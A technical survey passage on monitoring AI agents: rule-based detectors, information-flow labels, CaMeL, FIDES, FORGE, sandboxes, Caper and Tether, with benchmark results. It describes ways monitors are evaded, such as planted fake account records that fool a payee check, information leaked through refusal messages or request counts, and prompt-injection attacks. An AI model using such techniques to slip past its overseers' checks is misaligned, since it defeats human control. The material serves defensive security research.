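| Attacks flagged | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 347 of 483 chains (71.8%) |
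| Legitimate runs flagged | 36 of 123 (29.3%) | None in the benchmark |

The team fixed two errors in its keyword matching that validation had exposed, which raised the AgentDojo detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%. The monitoring software is unlikely to have caused further errors, because two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof, flagged the same number of STAC chains. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough in principle to prevent it.

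The general rules flagged 29.3% of legitimate runs, which is too many for a monitor that blocks actions automatically, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend using them only to select runs for human review. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of legitimate runs, because a banking agent's normal work includes paying people.

The team attributes this imprecision to the benchmarks rather than to the logic. None of the 6,899 recorded GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo contains an approval, and none could, because each run has a single user message at the start and nobody is there to approve anything later. The condition "needs an earlier approval" is therefore never met, and the rules flag every risky type of call, as a list of keywords would. In STAC, only three chains contain an approval before the harmful step. Neither benchmark records timestamps,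 so rules with a time window could not be tested on them. The team could show that such rules work as intended only on logs it wrote itself.

Approvals do appear in benchmarks that allow for them. On τ-bench, where agents must ask users to confirm changes, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes something. But τ-bench includes no attacks. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks combine this kind of user interaction with AgentDojo's attack labels. They also propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data and an identifier for any approval.

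The recordings already contain some history, and rules that use it do better. One such rule flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, it cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of legitimate banking runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 legitimate runs, so this is a difference of five false alarms. When the team pooled the runs of all the models in AgentDojo, the rule removed the false alarm from 75 of 700 legitimate banking runs.

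The payee rule also shows how an attacker can exploit a monitor's history. The team added one line, made to look like an account record naming the attacker, to the text the agent reads. The monitor then accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had flagged before. A similar line worked for 99% of the flagged emails to unknown recipients. The added line targets only the monitor's record, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the model again.

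To close this gap, the team made the monitor accept a name or address only from the result of a lookup that the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked after this change, and the rule caught as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms. On runs without planted lines, the weak and strong versions gave identical results, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the difference. Each of Dogwood's `response` events is similarly tied to a particular call. An attacker who can put a false entry in the directory will still get past either check.

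## Rules about where data came from and where it may go

An email to Alice that contains the confidential price table satisfies both the recipient rule and the one-email limit. To block it, the monitor needs a record of where the text came from. Information-flow control provides this record by labeling data, keeping the labels on it as it moves, and checking them before the data is sent anywhere.

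### Labels and joins

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label: a confidentiality label, which records who may read the data, and an integrity label, which records whether an attacker could have written it.

Labels are ordered from less to more restrictive, so public ⊑ confidential and trusted ⊑ untrusted. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data made from several parts takes the join of their labels, so public ⊔ confidential = confidential, and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

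A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. Removing readers makes the label more restrictive. The join of two labels is the intersection of their lists, because only people who may read every part may read the combination.

Suppose Alice is a customer, anyone may read the public summary, and only staff may read the confidential table. The agent merges the two, then adds a line from an email that another customer, Carol, sent to the employee. Costa and colleagues take an email's readers to be its sender and recipients, which gives these labels:

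| Text | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Trusted | Everyone |
| Confidential table | Trusted | Staff |
| Summary and table merged | Trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted | Everyone ∩ staff = staff |
| Merged text with Carol's line | Trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted | Staff ∩ {Carol, the employee} = the employee |

The monitor allows an email only if every recipient is permitted to read its text. Alice can receive the summary but not the merged text. Once the agent has added Carol's line, the employee's colleagues can't receive the merged text either.

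If Alice worked for the company, the operator would need a stricter rule that lets the agent send her only text that everyone may read.

The reader rule limits what an injected instruction can leak, but the instruction could still make the agent delete a file or send Alice something misleading. Costa and colleagues therefore have a second rule, under which the monitor allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced the call or its arguments.

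Operators can combine the two rules in different ways. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) allows a call to a tool that sends data out if the call satisfies either rule. The paper assumes that any disclosure is intentional if no untrusted text has reached the agent. This stops attackers from extracting secrets, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking them by mistake. The summary and the table are both trusted, so an agent that merged them by accident could send the result to Alice. To enforce "nothing confidential leaves the company", operators have to apply the reader rule to every email.

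### What happens when a model does the merging

In an ordinary program, a monitor can trace which variables go into an output. A language model reads its whole conversation as one sequence, and any part of it may affect any word the model writes. Without further information, the only safe label for the output is the join of the labels on everything the model has read.

This leads to over-labelling. After the agent opens the confidential table, everything it writes counts as confidential, even a message that says only "Thanks, see you on Monday". After it reads one outside email, every later call counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect by adding labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o. With no attack, its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

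*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separating different sources inside a model as an open research problem, though partial methods exist. A method by Siddiqui and colleagues looks for a smaller set of messages that yields a comparable answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the output needs only their labels. The RTBAS system uses the model's attention patterns or a second model to judge which inputs mattered, which makes that judgement part of the trusted computing base.

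CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It uses two models, and only one of them reads untrusted text. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, the employee's task would go through these steps:

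1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the program needs something from a piece of free text, a separate quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the answer cannot give the privileged model new instructions.
4. Every value carries a record of its sources and its permitted readers.
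5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function on the tool, the arguments and their records. The function returns "allow" or "deny".

If the company's report tool returned the summary and the table as separate fields, the program could be as short as this:

```
report = read_report("sales")
alice = find_contact("Alice")
send_email(to=alice.address, body=report.summary)
```

An instruction hidden in the report cannot add a line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any tool opened the report. Injected text can still corrupt a value that the quarantined model extracts, such as an address in an incoming email, but a policy can reject that value based on the record of its sources. If the privileged model mistakenly wrote `report.table` in the last line, a check against the list of readers would stop the email.

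CaMeL trusts the user's request, the privileged model, the tools, the interpreter, the policy functions and the records attached to the data, but not the quarantined model. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) object to trusting the user's request, because an attacker can persuade an employee to paste in a request the attacker wrote.

The fixed program also limits what the agent can do. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. A request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list" gives the privileged model very little to plan from.

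Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks under its strict default policy. They took the figure from another source in mid-2025 and cite the wrong paper for CaMeL, so it deserves some caution. Kolluri and colleagues consider CaMeL's security guarantees to be on a par with those of FIDES. Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL's second model roughly doubles the number of model calls. They estimate, from GPT-4's typical response times rather than measurements of CaMeL, that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

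### FIDES: labels inside the planning loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses each call after the previous result. It also keeps a label for the conversation so far, which starts as trusted and public. One turn of the loop works like this:

1. A tool returns its result with labels, either one for the whole result or one for each field.
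2. If a field's label is not at or below the conversation's label, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0.subject`. The conversation's label does not change.
3. The model proposes its next call and may use that name as an argument.
4. FIDES replaces the name with the stored content, which keeps its own label.
5. The policy engine checks the label of the call and the label of each argument. If they pass, the tool runs. Otherwise the model receives a refusal and can try something else.

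In the example, the model would receive the public summary itself but only the name of the confidential table. It could write to Alice freely, since its conversation would still be public. If it put the table's name in the email, the reader rule would block the call.

Sometimes the model's next step depends on what a variable contains. The model can open the variable, but this raises the conversation's label and restricts later calls. Alternatively, it can send a question to an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the joined labels of everything the isolated model received.

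FIDES can also restrict the isolated model's answer to a type, which becomes part of the answer's label. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The isolated model first answers yes or no, and the main model reads that answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text to influence a consequential action, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. An attacker can still cause a false "yes" and put a bogus meeting in the calendar.

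The trusted parts are the user's messages, the system prompt, the tools and their descriptions, the planning loop, the policy engine and the labels. Kolluri and colleagues also list the planning model as trusted. Trust in the model matters when a policy allows any call from an untainted conversation, because nothing then checks the model's errors. The reader rule doesn't depend on this trust, as long as the labels are right.

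Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with no attack under way:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the performance lost to over-labelling, except in the travel tasks. Many travel tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text, so over-labelling did not hurt the ordinary agent there, while GPT-4o's mistakes with variables hurt FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were intended, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

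Without a policy, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the team's manual review reduced this to zero by excluding attempts that the policy had blocked, actions that it allowed, and injections that only changed some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy. An injected email could still make the isolated model write a misleading summary, which the agent would send.

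The test also left out parts of the design. FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, and the agent did not use restricted answer types. The team published no timings, but acknowledged that each question to the isolated model adds a turn, which uses more time and tokens. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

### FORGE: rules over a graph of dependencies

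FORGE, the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues, computes labels only when it has to give a verdict on a call. Until then, it records events (messages, tool calls and tool results) in a graph, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. When a model writes a message, FORGE links that message to every message in the history the model received.

The policy is written in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. The employee's confidentiality constraint takes three rules, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

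```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Suppose event 1 is the tool result containing the confidential table, event 2 is the message the model writes after reading it, and event 3 is the email call in that message. The graph records that event 1 is sensitive, that event 2 depends on event 1, and that event 3 depends on event 2. The first rule marks event 1 as secret. The second rule passes the mark to event 2 and then to event 3. Event 3 sends data outside the company, so the third rule denies it. The second rule refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length, and Datalog still always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts.

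In Palumbo and colleagues' published version, the last rule applies only if untrusted text also influenced the email. Like Kolluri and colleagues' either-or policy, that version stops an attacker from stealing the table through an injection, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending the table by mistake, so the employee needs the rule without the extra condition.

The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. If one agent reads the confidential table while another emails Alice using the public summary, the email doesn't depend on the table, so FORGE can allow it. A monitor that relied on the order of events in a log might block the email because the read came first.

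The graph does not prevent over-labelling within a single agent's conversation, because each new message depends on the whole history. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy, called a provenance policy, which checks whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. An email to Alice could pass because the employee named her, even if the agent had already read an outside email. As described, these checks cover only the action and its target, so the employee would still need a rule about the email's text.

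The team compared this policy with the FIDES policy, running both in FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. All the agents in the table also had a prompting defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting defence only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
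| With the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| With the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

If attempts that FORGE fully blocked count as failures, the success rates fall to 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The remaining successes occurred in the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check in this setup.

The comparison probably understates what FIDES can do, because Palumbo and colleagues applied its policy to AgentDojo's built-in agent, apparently without the hidden variables that let FIDES work around the policy's restrictions. The provenance policy raised mean runtime by about 30% but median runtime by only about 6%, so a minority of slow runs, perhaps those in which the agent retried after a refusal, account for most of the increase in the mean.

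A much simpler defence was run in the same test. A model chose in advance which tools each task needed, and the agent could use only those. This defence let 3.1% of attacks through and completed 73.4% of tasks, which was more tasks than either policy completed. But it offers no guarantee, because an attack that needs only the chosen tools can still succeed.

FORGE trusts the code that intercepts actions and records events, the graph, the Datalog engine, the policy and the facts about which inputs are sensitive, but not the model. A missing edge in the graph can let a secret leak, so the monitor waits until its copy of the graph contains everything the call depends on. An unnecessary edge only causes extra blocking. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that if a monitored function starts several tasks in parallel, some of their messages may not be in the graph when the monitor decides. FORGE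 also misses actions that bypass the instrumented code, such as data written straight to a network socket.

### Who may change a label

Isolation doesn't help if the agent has to act on the untrusted text. Suppose a colleague emails the employee a list of ten jobs and the employee asks the agent to do them. The agent has to read the list, which makes every later call untrusted. Somebody can then relabel the list as trusted, which is called endorsement. The equivalent for confidentiality is declassification, which lets more people read the data.

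Kolluri and colleagues built the agent Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia gives the model information about the labels and policies, and lets it request the user's endorsement of a variable before opening it. For the list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. The model chooses when to request an endorsement, but only the user's answer changes the label. However, an endorsement covers the whole email, including any line the user overlooked.

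Prudentia omits declassification because whether private data should be revealed depends on the situation. It might be fine to send the price table to an auditor but not to Alice. Instead, the user approves the particular email, and the table keeps its label.

A policy can also authorise some relabelling in advance, as FIDES can for yes-or-no answers. The tool in Agenra that extracts a report's public fields does something similar for confidentiality, since its input is private and its output is public. The company then has to trust that tool to leave out every confidential field. Costa and colleagues also mention upgrading a document to trusted once an injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

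Whoever would bear the consequences of relabeling data should have the authority to do it. The employee can reasonably endorse a colleague's list of jobs, but the company, or someone it has put in charge of the data, should decide whether to declassify the price table. The agent may request either change, but as with any change that widens its permissions, it must not be able to approve its own request.

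Tests of task completion usually ignore the time people spend on relabelling and approvals. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes label-based systems look worse than they are. The tests count a task as failed if the policy blocks a necessary call, but let an unprotected agent act freely. In real use, people would often require approval for each of that agent's consequential calls.

The team therefore counted how many human decisions each agent needed across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 decisions on average. Adding labels cut this to 32.4, because the agent then asked only when a call broke the policy, and FIDES cut it to 18.8. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 decisions and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. When nobody was available to ask, o3-mini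 completed 59.1% of tasks in Prudentia, 50.1% in FIDES and 24.3% as an ordinary agent.

These counts come from runs without attacks and assume the person would approve every request. They don't measure how often a tired user would endorse a malicious email. Asking fewer questions should help, since people who see many prompts start approving them without reading.

### Information that moves without the data

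Labels track data as it moves, but an observer can also learn something from which calls the agent makes. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number. The requests are identical and contain nothing confidential, but the site's owner can learn the number by counting them in the server's log.

FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers the data that calls carry but not what someone can infer from the sequence of calls. Preventing that inference completely would require noninterference, which they, like Dongol, judged too strict for a useful agent.

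A refusal can convey information in the same way. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes an injected instruction that makes the agent try to open a protected file. The monitor refuses, but if the message is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent has learned that the file exists. It can then email that fact, and the email passes every label check because no data came from the file. Chinaei proposes recording refusals in the dependency graph and treating the agent's next call as possibly influenced by them, which will sometimes flag a harmless call. An operator could instead return the same message whether a file is forbidden or missing, but an honest agent would then have less information for choosing what to try next.

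## Shell commands whose effects are unknown until they run

CaMeL and FIDES can carry labels from a tool's result into an email because somebody has described what each tool reads and returns. Nobody has done this for an arbitrary shell command. If the employee's agent runs `python3 make_summary.py`, the command alone doesn't show which files the script opens, whether the confidential table is one of them, or whether the script sends anything over the network.

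In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The effect of `make clean` depends on the project's Makefile. In one project it deletes only the `build` folder, but in another it deletes the source code and its version history. A monitor that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases. Running the command would show the difference, but only after deleting the second project's source code.

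### Judging a command by its text

*CARE* (2026) describes a checker that puts each command into a standard form and collects evidence about its structure, the paths it names and known patterns. The checker returns "allow", "warn" or "deny" before the command has any effect. It evaluates each command in isolation and keeps no record of earlier ones, for example one that copied confidential data into a harmless-looking file.

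A checker like this must also read the command exactly as the shell will. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a cautious approach that uses a strict reading to approve commands and a permissive one to refuse them. A command runs without asking the user only if the strict reading accounts for every character, and anything else goes to the user. This causes more approval requests for odd but harmless commands. The paper lists the problem as open, and its own software does not yet meet the requirement.

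The text of a command such as `make clean` doesn't show what the Makefile will make it do. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command starts a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Under six existing systems, most of which check only text, between 35.3% and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. When the text-based systems blocked a dangerous task, they also tended to block its harmless twin, because they couldn't tell the two apart.

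### Confining every command in the same way

A sandbox can limit the damage from a command without predicting what the command will do. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits for Codex, the company's coding agent. Commands may write inside the project folder, except in a few protected directories. They may read most of the disk, because compilers and build tools need files throughout the machine. They have no network access, which stops them from uploading what they read but also from downloading software packages. OpenAI acknowledges that a command can still do harm inside the project, such as by changing a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox.

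Such coarse limits are poorly suited to the employee's task. With the network off, a script can't send Alice the summary. If the sandbox lets the script reach the mail service, it can also send the confidential table, unless the sandbox hides that file.

The sandbox may also fail to start. According to GitLab, its agent platform normally runs each job in a sandbox, but a job that lacks the necessary privileges runs without one and logs a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. GitLab still can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image, because the image determines which sandbox program the job finds.

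### Replacing the shell

An operator can instead give the agent a shell or scripting language whose every operation goes through the monitor. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes one such system, Rex. The agent writes scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the host computer. A script has to call AWS's library to open a file or contact a server, and the library checks the request with Cedar before making the system call. Nobody has to work out in advance which file a script will open, because the check happens when the script tries to open it. But the agent can use only the operations that the library provides.

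Strands Box, also from AWS, stays closer to an ordinary command line. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that it is in developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon. A kernel sandbox encloses the agent, and everything the agent runs or sends out must pass through a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker that relays calls to MCP servers, or a gateway for web requests. Each of these four checkpoints submits the action to a Dogwood engine, which denies anything that no rule permits.

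All four checkpoints write to one event history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read from a customer-data folder, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. The employee's company could use the same kind of rule to block email after any read of the confidential pages. Rules can also limit how often an agent acts. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes, and the fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule.

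This design puts two interpreters and several protocol handlers into the trusted computing base. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's article on the design, concedes that Strands Box has more code to trust than other sandboxes and that a bug in it could let an action bypass the policy. AWS wrote this code in Rust and fuzzed it, running it on large numbers of generated inputs to look for failures.

The history also omits some file events. If the operator grants the agent access to a file directly in the configuration, reads and writes to that file never reach the policy engine. Sistla and colleagues, who built the competing system Tether, add that the shell records file events only for commands it implements itself. Other permitted programs run in a separate sandbox that produces no file events.

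Brooker admits that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write. AWS has since announced Greenlight, a service that helps teams draft policies and can deploy approved ones to Strands Box, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

### Running a command provisionally

The last option is to run the real command but hold back its effects. A copy-on-write layer can do this for files. The command reads the existing files, but its writes go to a temporary layer on top. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux sandbox with such a layer. When the sandbox exits, the surrounding software can commit the captured changes, discard them or keep them for later.

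In Caper, built by Wu and colleagues, a language model decides which changes to commit. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command inside it. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the kernel) and withholds the output from the agent. It then reduces the record to a few kilobytes about changed files, attempted connections, output and reads of credentials. The approving model compares these effects with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the new state and releases the output; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was refused.

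Caper let 7.8% of the 102 dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 1.0% of their harmless counterparts. On SABER, a benchmark with 682 shell tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of cases with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the six other systems. Wu and colleagues also gave the approver predicted effects instead of observed ones. Harm fell but false blocking did not, which suggests that running the command to observe its effects is worthwhile. Each system attempted each task only once, so small differences between systems mean little.

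Restoring a snapshot cannot recall data that has left the machine, so Caper disables the container's network. But the employee's agent needs the network to email Alice, so its monitor has to decide whether to allow each request while the command is still running.

### How Tether reaches a verdict

Tether comes from Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. It combines provisional execution with labels and a written policy, and no language model takes part in the verdict. For each command, it does the following:

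1. Its execution component, Isolate, places a copy-on-write layer over the filesystem and runs the command there while recording its system calls.
2. A local proxy holds each outgoing request and records the destination and, where it can read them, the contents.
3. Isolate works out which process read and wrote which files, follows data that one process passes to another, and translates the record into abstract actions such as `copy`.
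4. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the policy. If it allows the action, it updates the labels.
5. If the monitor has allowed every action, Tether commits the file changes. Otherwise it discards them.

A program usually waits for a reply to its request before it continues, so the proxy can't hold the request until the whole command has finished. Tether checks the actions the command took before the request, then forwards or drops it. If the command breaks a rule later, Tether can discard its file changes but can't take back a request it has already forwarded.

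The monitor's state has three parts: a label for each file or network address, a label for the agent's context (everything the agent has read so far), and the agent's privilege level. Eleven abstract actions can occur:

| Action | What happened | Change to the state |
|---|---|---|
| `read`, `recvNet` | Data from a file or the network reached the agent | The context takes the join of its own label and the data's |
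| `write` | A process changed a file without having read any other file | The file takes the join of its own label and the context's |
| `create` | A process made a new file or folder | The new content takes the context's label |
| `delete` | A process removed a file | The file's labels return to the lowest level |
| `copy`, `concatenate`, `downloadNet` | Data went into a file without passing through the agent | The file takes the joined labels of its sources and its folder |
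| `sendNet`, `uploadNet` | Data went to the network from the agent's context or from a file | None |
| `escalatePrivilege` | The agent changed its privilege level | The new level |

Separating `read` from `copy` reduces over-labelling. When a command copies the confidential table and prints nothing, none of the table enters the agent's context, so the context keeps its label and only the new file is labelled confidential. If the command prints any of the table, Isolate records a `read`, because the output goes to the agent.

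### The same upload, allowed and then refused

In the paper's main example, a company labels its inventory file, `data/servers.csv`, as Sensitive. A status report, `scratch/report.txt`, is Public. The agent may upload public files to GitHub, and a simplified version of the rule looks like this:

```
rule restrict_upload_exfil:
on uploadNet(src, dest)
if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
then allow else deny
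```

Here `σ[src, content]` is the label on the contents of the file being uploaded. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and then runs the upload command again:

| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `uploadNet(report.txt, api.github.com)` | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | `copy(servers.csv, report.txt)` | Public | Allow, since no rule forbids it | Sensitive |
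| Upload the report | `uploadNet(report.txt, api.github.com)` | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical, but Tether's decision changes because the file's label has changed. Copying the inventory through a temporary file first also copies its label, so the same rule denies the upload. The agent can still upload a file copied from a public template.

Dogwood keeps a log of events instead of labels on files. A Dogwood rule can deny the second upload by searching the log for a copy from the inventory to the report. It needs another pattern to recognise a chain of two copies, and another for three. If there are m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, which is 120 for three kinds and up to four copies. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory. It would work for chains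 of any length but would also block uploading the copy of the public template.

Sistla and colleagues wrote these Dogwood rules themselves. They did not run Strands Box on their benchmarks, because its built-in shell doesn't support arbitrary Linux programs, so no measurements compare the two systems directly.

### Proving something about a particular policy

Tether's general theorems hold for any policy, including a bad one. Sistla and colleagues therefore also prove that the 24-rule policy in their experiments satisfies seven safety properties. These hold for every starting assignment of labels and for sequences of allowed actions of any length. One property is that if the agent's context starts without the label Secret, it never acquires that label.

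This property follows by induction. The labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Only `read` and `recvNet` can raise the context's label, and the policy denies both when the data is Secret. Joining two labels below Secret never gives Secret. So if the context starts below Secret, it stays below Secret after any number of allowed actions. The paper's theorem also shows that data labelled Secret at the start cannot reach the context through other files.

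To check a property of this kind, an engineer describes the state that must never occur. A language model then tries either to write a Lean proof that no allowed sequence leads to that state or to find a sequence that does. Lean checks the result.

All these theorems take the abstract actions as given. The link between real commands and abstract actions is unproven, and if Isolate overlooks a copy, the new file gets too low a label. The team therefore tested the link by fuzzing. A generator creates a chain of file operations with known correct labels and runs it inside Isolate, choosing at random among the many ordinary ways to move data on Linux. The team then compares the verdict and the final labels with the correct ones.

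The team also had an agent built on Gemini 3.8 Flash attack Tether. Five tasks required the agent to send a protected file to an outside address, and five required it to alter a protected path, with up to 15 rounds per task. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, as the team repaired the gaps in Isolate that the attacks had exposed. A second model filtered out actions outside the channels Tether covers, so the 0% applies only to attacks through those channels. Sistla and colleagues argue that each successful attack on a deterministic monitor points to a specific bug, whereas a prompt adjusted after an attack may fail again on a similar input. That is an advantage, but ten tasks and one attacking model can have exposed only some of the bugs.

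### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for their main evaluation. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration in 88 Linux containers, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in ten environments modelled on production systems. The agent has only a legitimate task in benign runs, but also pursues a harmful side task in adversarial ones.

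The team compared Tether with auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed actions. They ran an open-source implementation with Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy and labels added to its instructions. The table gives the number of runs that each monitor blocked:

| Runs blocked | Tether | Auto mode, default | Auto mode with the policy |
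|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, MonitoringBenchHonest (199) | 199 | 173 | 164 |
| Adversarial, LinuxArena (145) | 145 | 142 | 143 |
| **All adversarial (344)** | **344 (100%)** | **315 (91.6%)** | **307 (89.2%)** |
| Benign, MonitoringBenchHonest (218) | 5 | 77 | 32 |
| Benign, LinuxArena (1,372) | 69 | 78 | 23 |
| **All benign (1,590)** | **74 (4.7%)** | **155 (9.7%)** | **55 (3.5%)** |

Most of Tether's lead comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed two attacks and blocked only a third as many benign runs as Tether. Across both benchmarks, it disrupted slightly less legitimate work than Tether but let 37 attacks through.

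Auto mode could not detect attacks inside scripts, where the command line gives no sign of them. When its instructions included the policy, it applied the list of permitted hosts inconsistently. It also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. These failures support checking observed effects against explicit rules, at least where such rules exist.

Tether's 74 false positives have three causes. In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected system file its task had not mentioned, often while installing software. In seven, it contacted a host the task had not declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct and suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases. In the remaining 17, about 1% of all benign runs, a search command opened files labelled Secret or Sensitive.

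Because real attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can block many more benign runs than attacks. If one run in a thousand were an attack and Tether still blocked 4.7% of benign runs, it would block about 47 benign runs for every attack it stopped.

### What the 100% leaves out

In all 344 attacks, every action ran in the foreground, left a trace and belonged to a type that Tether models. The team excluded runs that depended on services it couldn't imitate and runs it couldn't replay to the end. It also didn't score runs with background processes or database queries. The 100% score therefore shows that the policy and the tracing worked on attacks that Tether can represent, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks Tether would stop on a company's servers.

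The team also refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks. A language model proposed rules, and the team ran them on the traces and checked the safety properties in Lean, repeating this until the policy stopped over-blocking benign runs. The team took each task's labels and permitted hosts from the description of the legitimate task, without using information about the attack, which reduces the risk that the policy was tailored to particular attacks. But the team adjusted the shared rules on the same benchmarks it used for scoring, so a test on an unfamiliar benchmark would be stronger evidence. A company that adopted Tether would also have to label its files and list the permitted hosts for each kind of task.

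Some attacks can't be detected from the files and connections an agent uses. An agent that plants a flaw in a source file performs the same `write` as an agent that repairs one. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena can be judged only by reading their content. It is unclear from the paper whether these are percentages of all the runs the team could replay or only of those outside the scored set. No rule about data flow can settle these cases. The team suggests adding a trusted classifier that reads the content, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

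Background processes appear in 36.3% of runs and databases in 71.5%. Tether can detect these operations and block them or ask the user, but it doesn't model what happens inside them. A rule that forbids all database access would stop the theft of a customer table, but it would also stop an employee's agent from looking up last month's sales.

### Assumed flows and missing channels

System calls show that a process read one file and later wrote another, but not whether the second file contains anything from the first. Isolate treats it as if it does. A recursive search through a folder likewise counts as reading every file in it, even if the search prints only one line from a public document. The agent's context may then carry the label Secret or Sensitive, and Tether blocks later actions that would have been harmless. Sistla and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of monitoring system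 calls.

The assumption would interfere with the employee's task. Suppose the whole sales report is labelled Sensitive and the agent runs a script that saves only its public summary in a new file. Isolate records a copy from the report to the summary, so the summary becomes Sensitive and the monitor blocks the agent from sending it to Alice. The operator would have to store the summary separately beforehand or authorise a trusted script to lower the label. Tether has no action for lowering a label, though according to the paper one would be easy to add. Tether also doesn't count actions yet, so it could not enforce the "once" in the employee's task.

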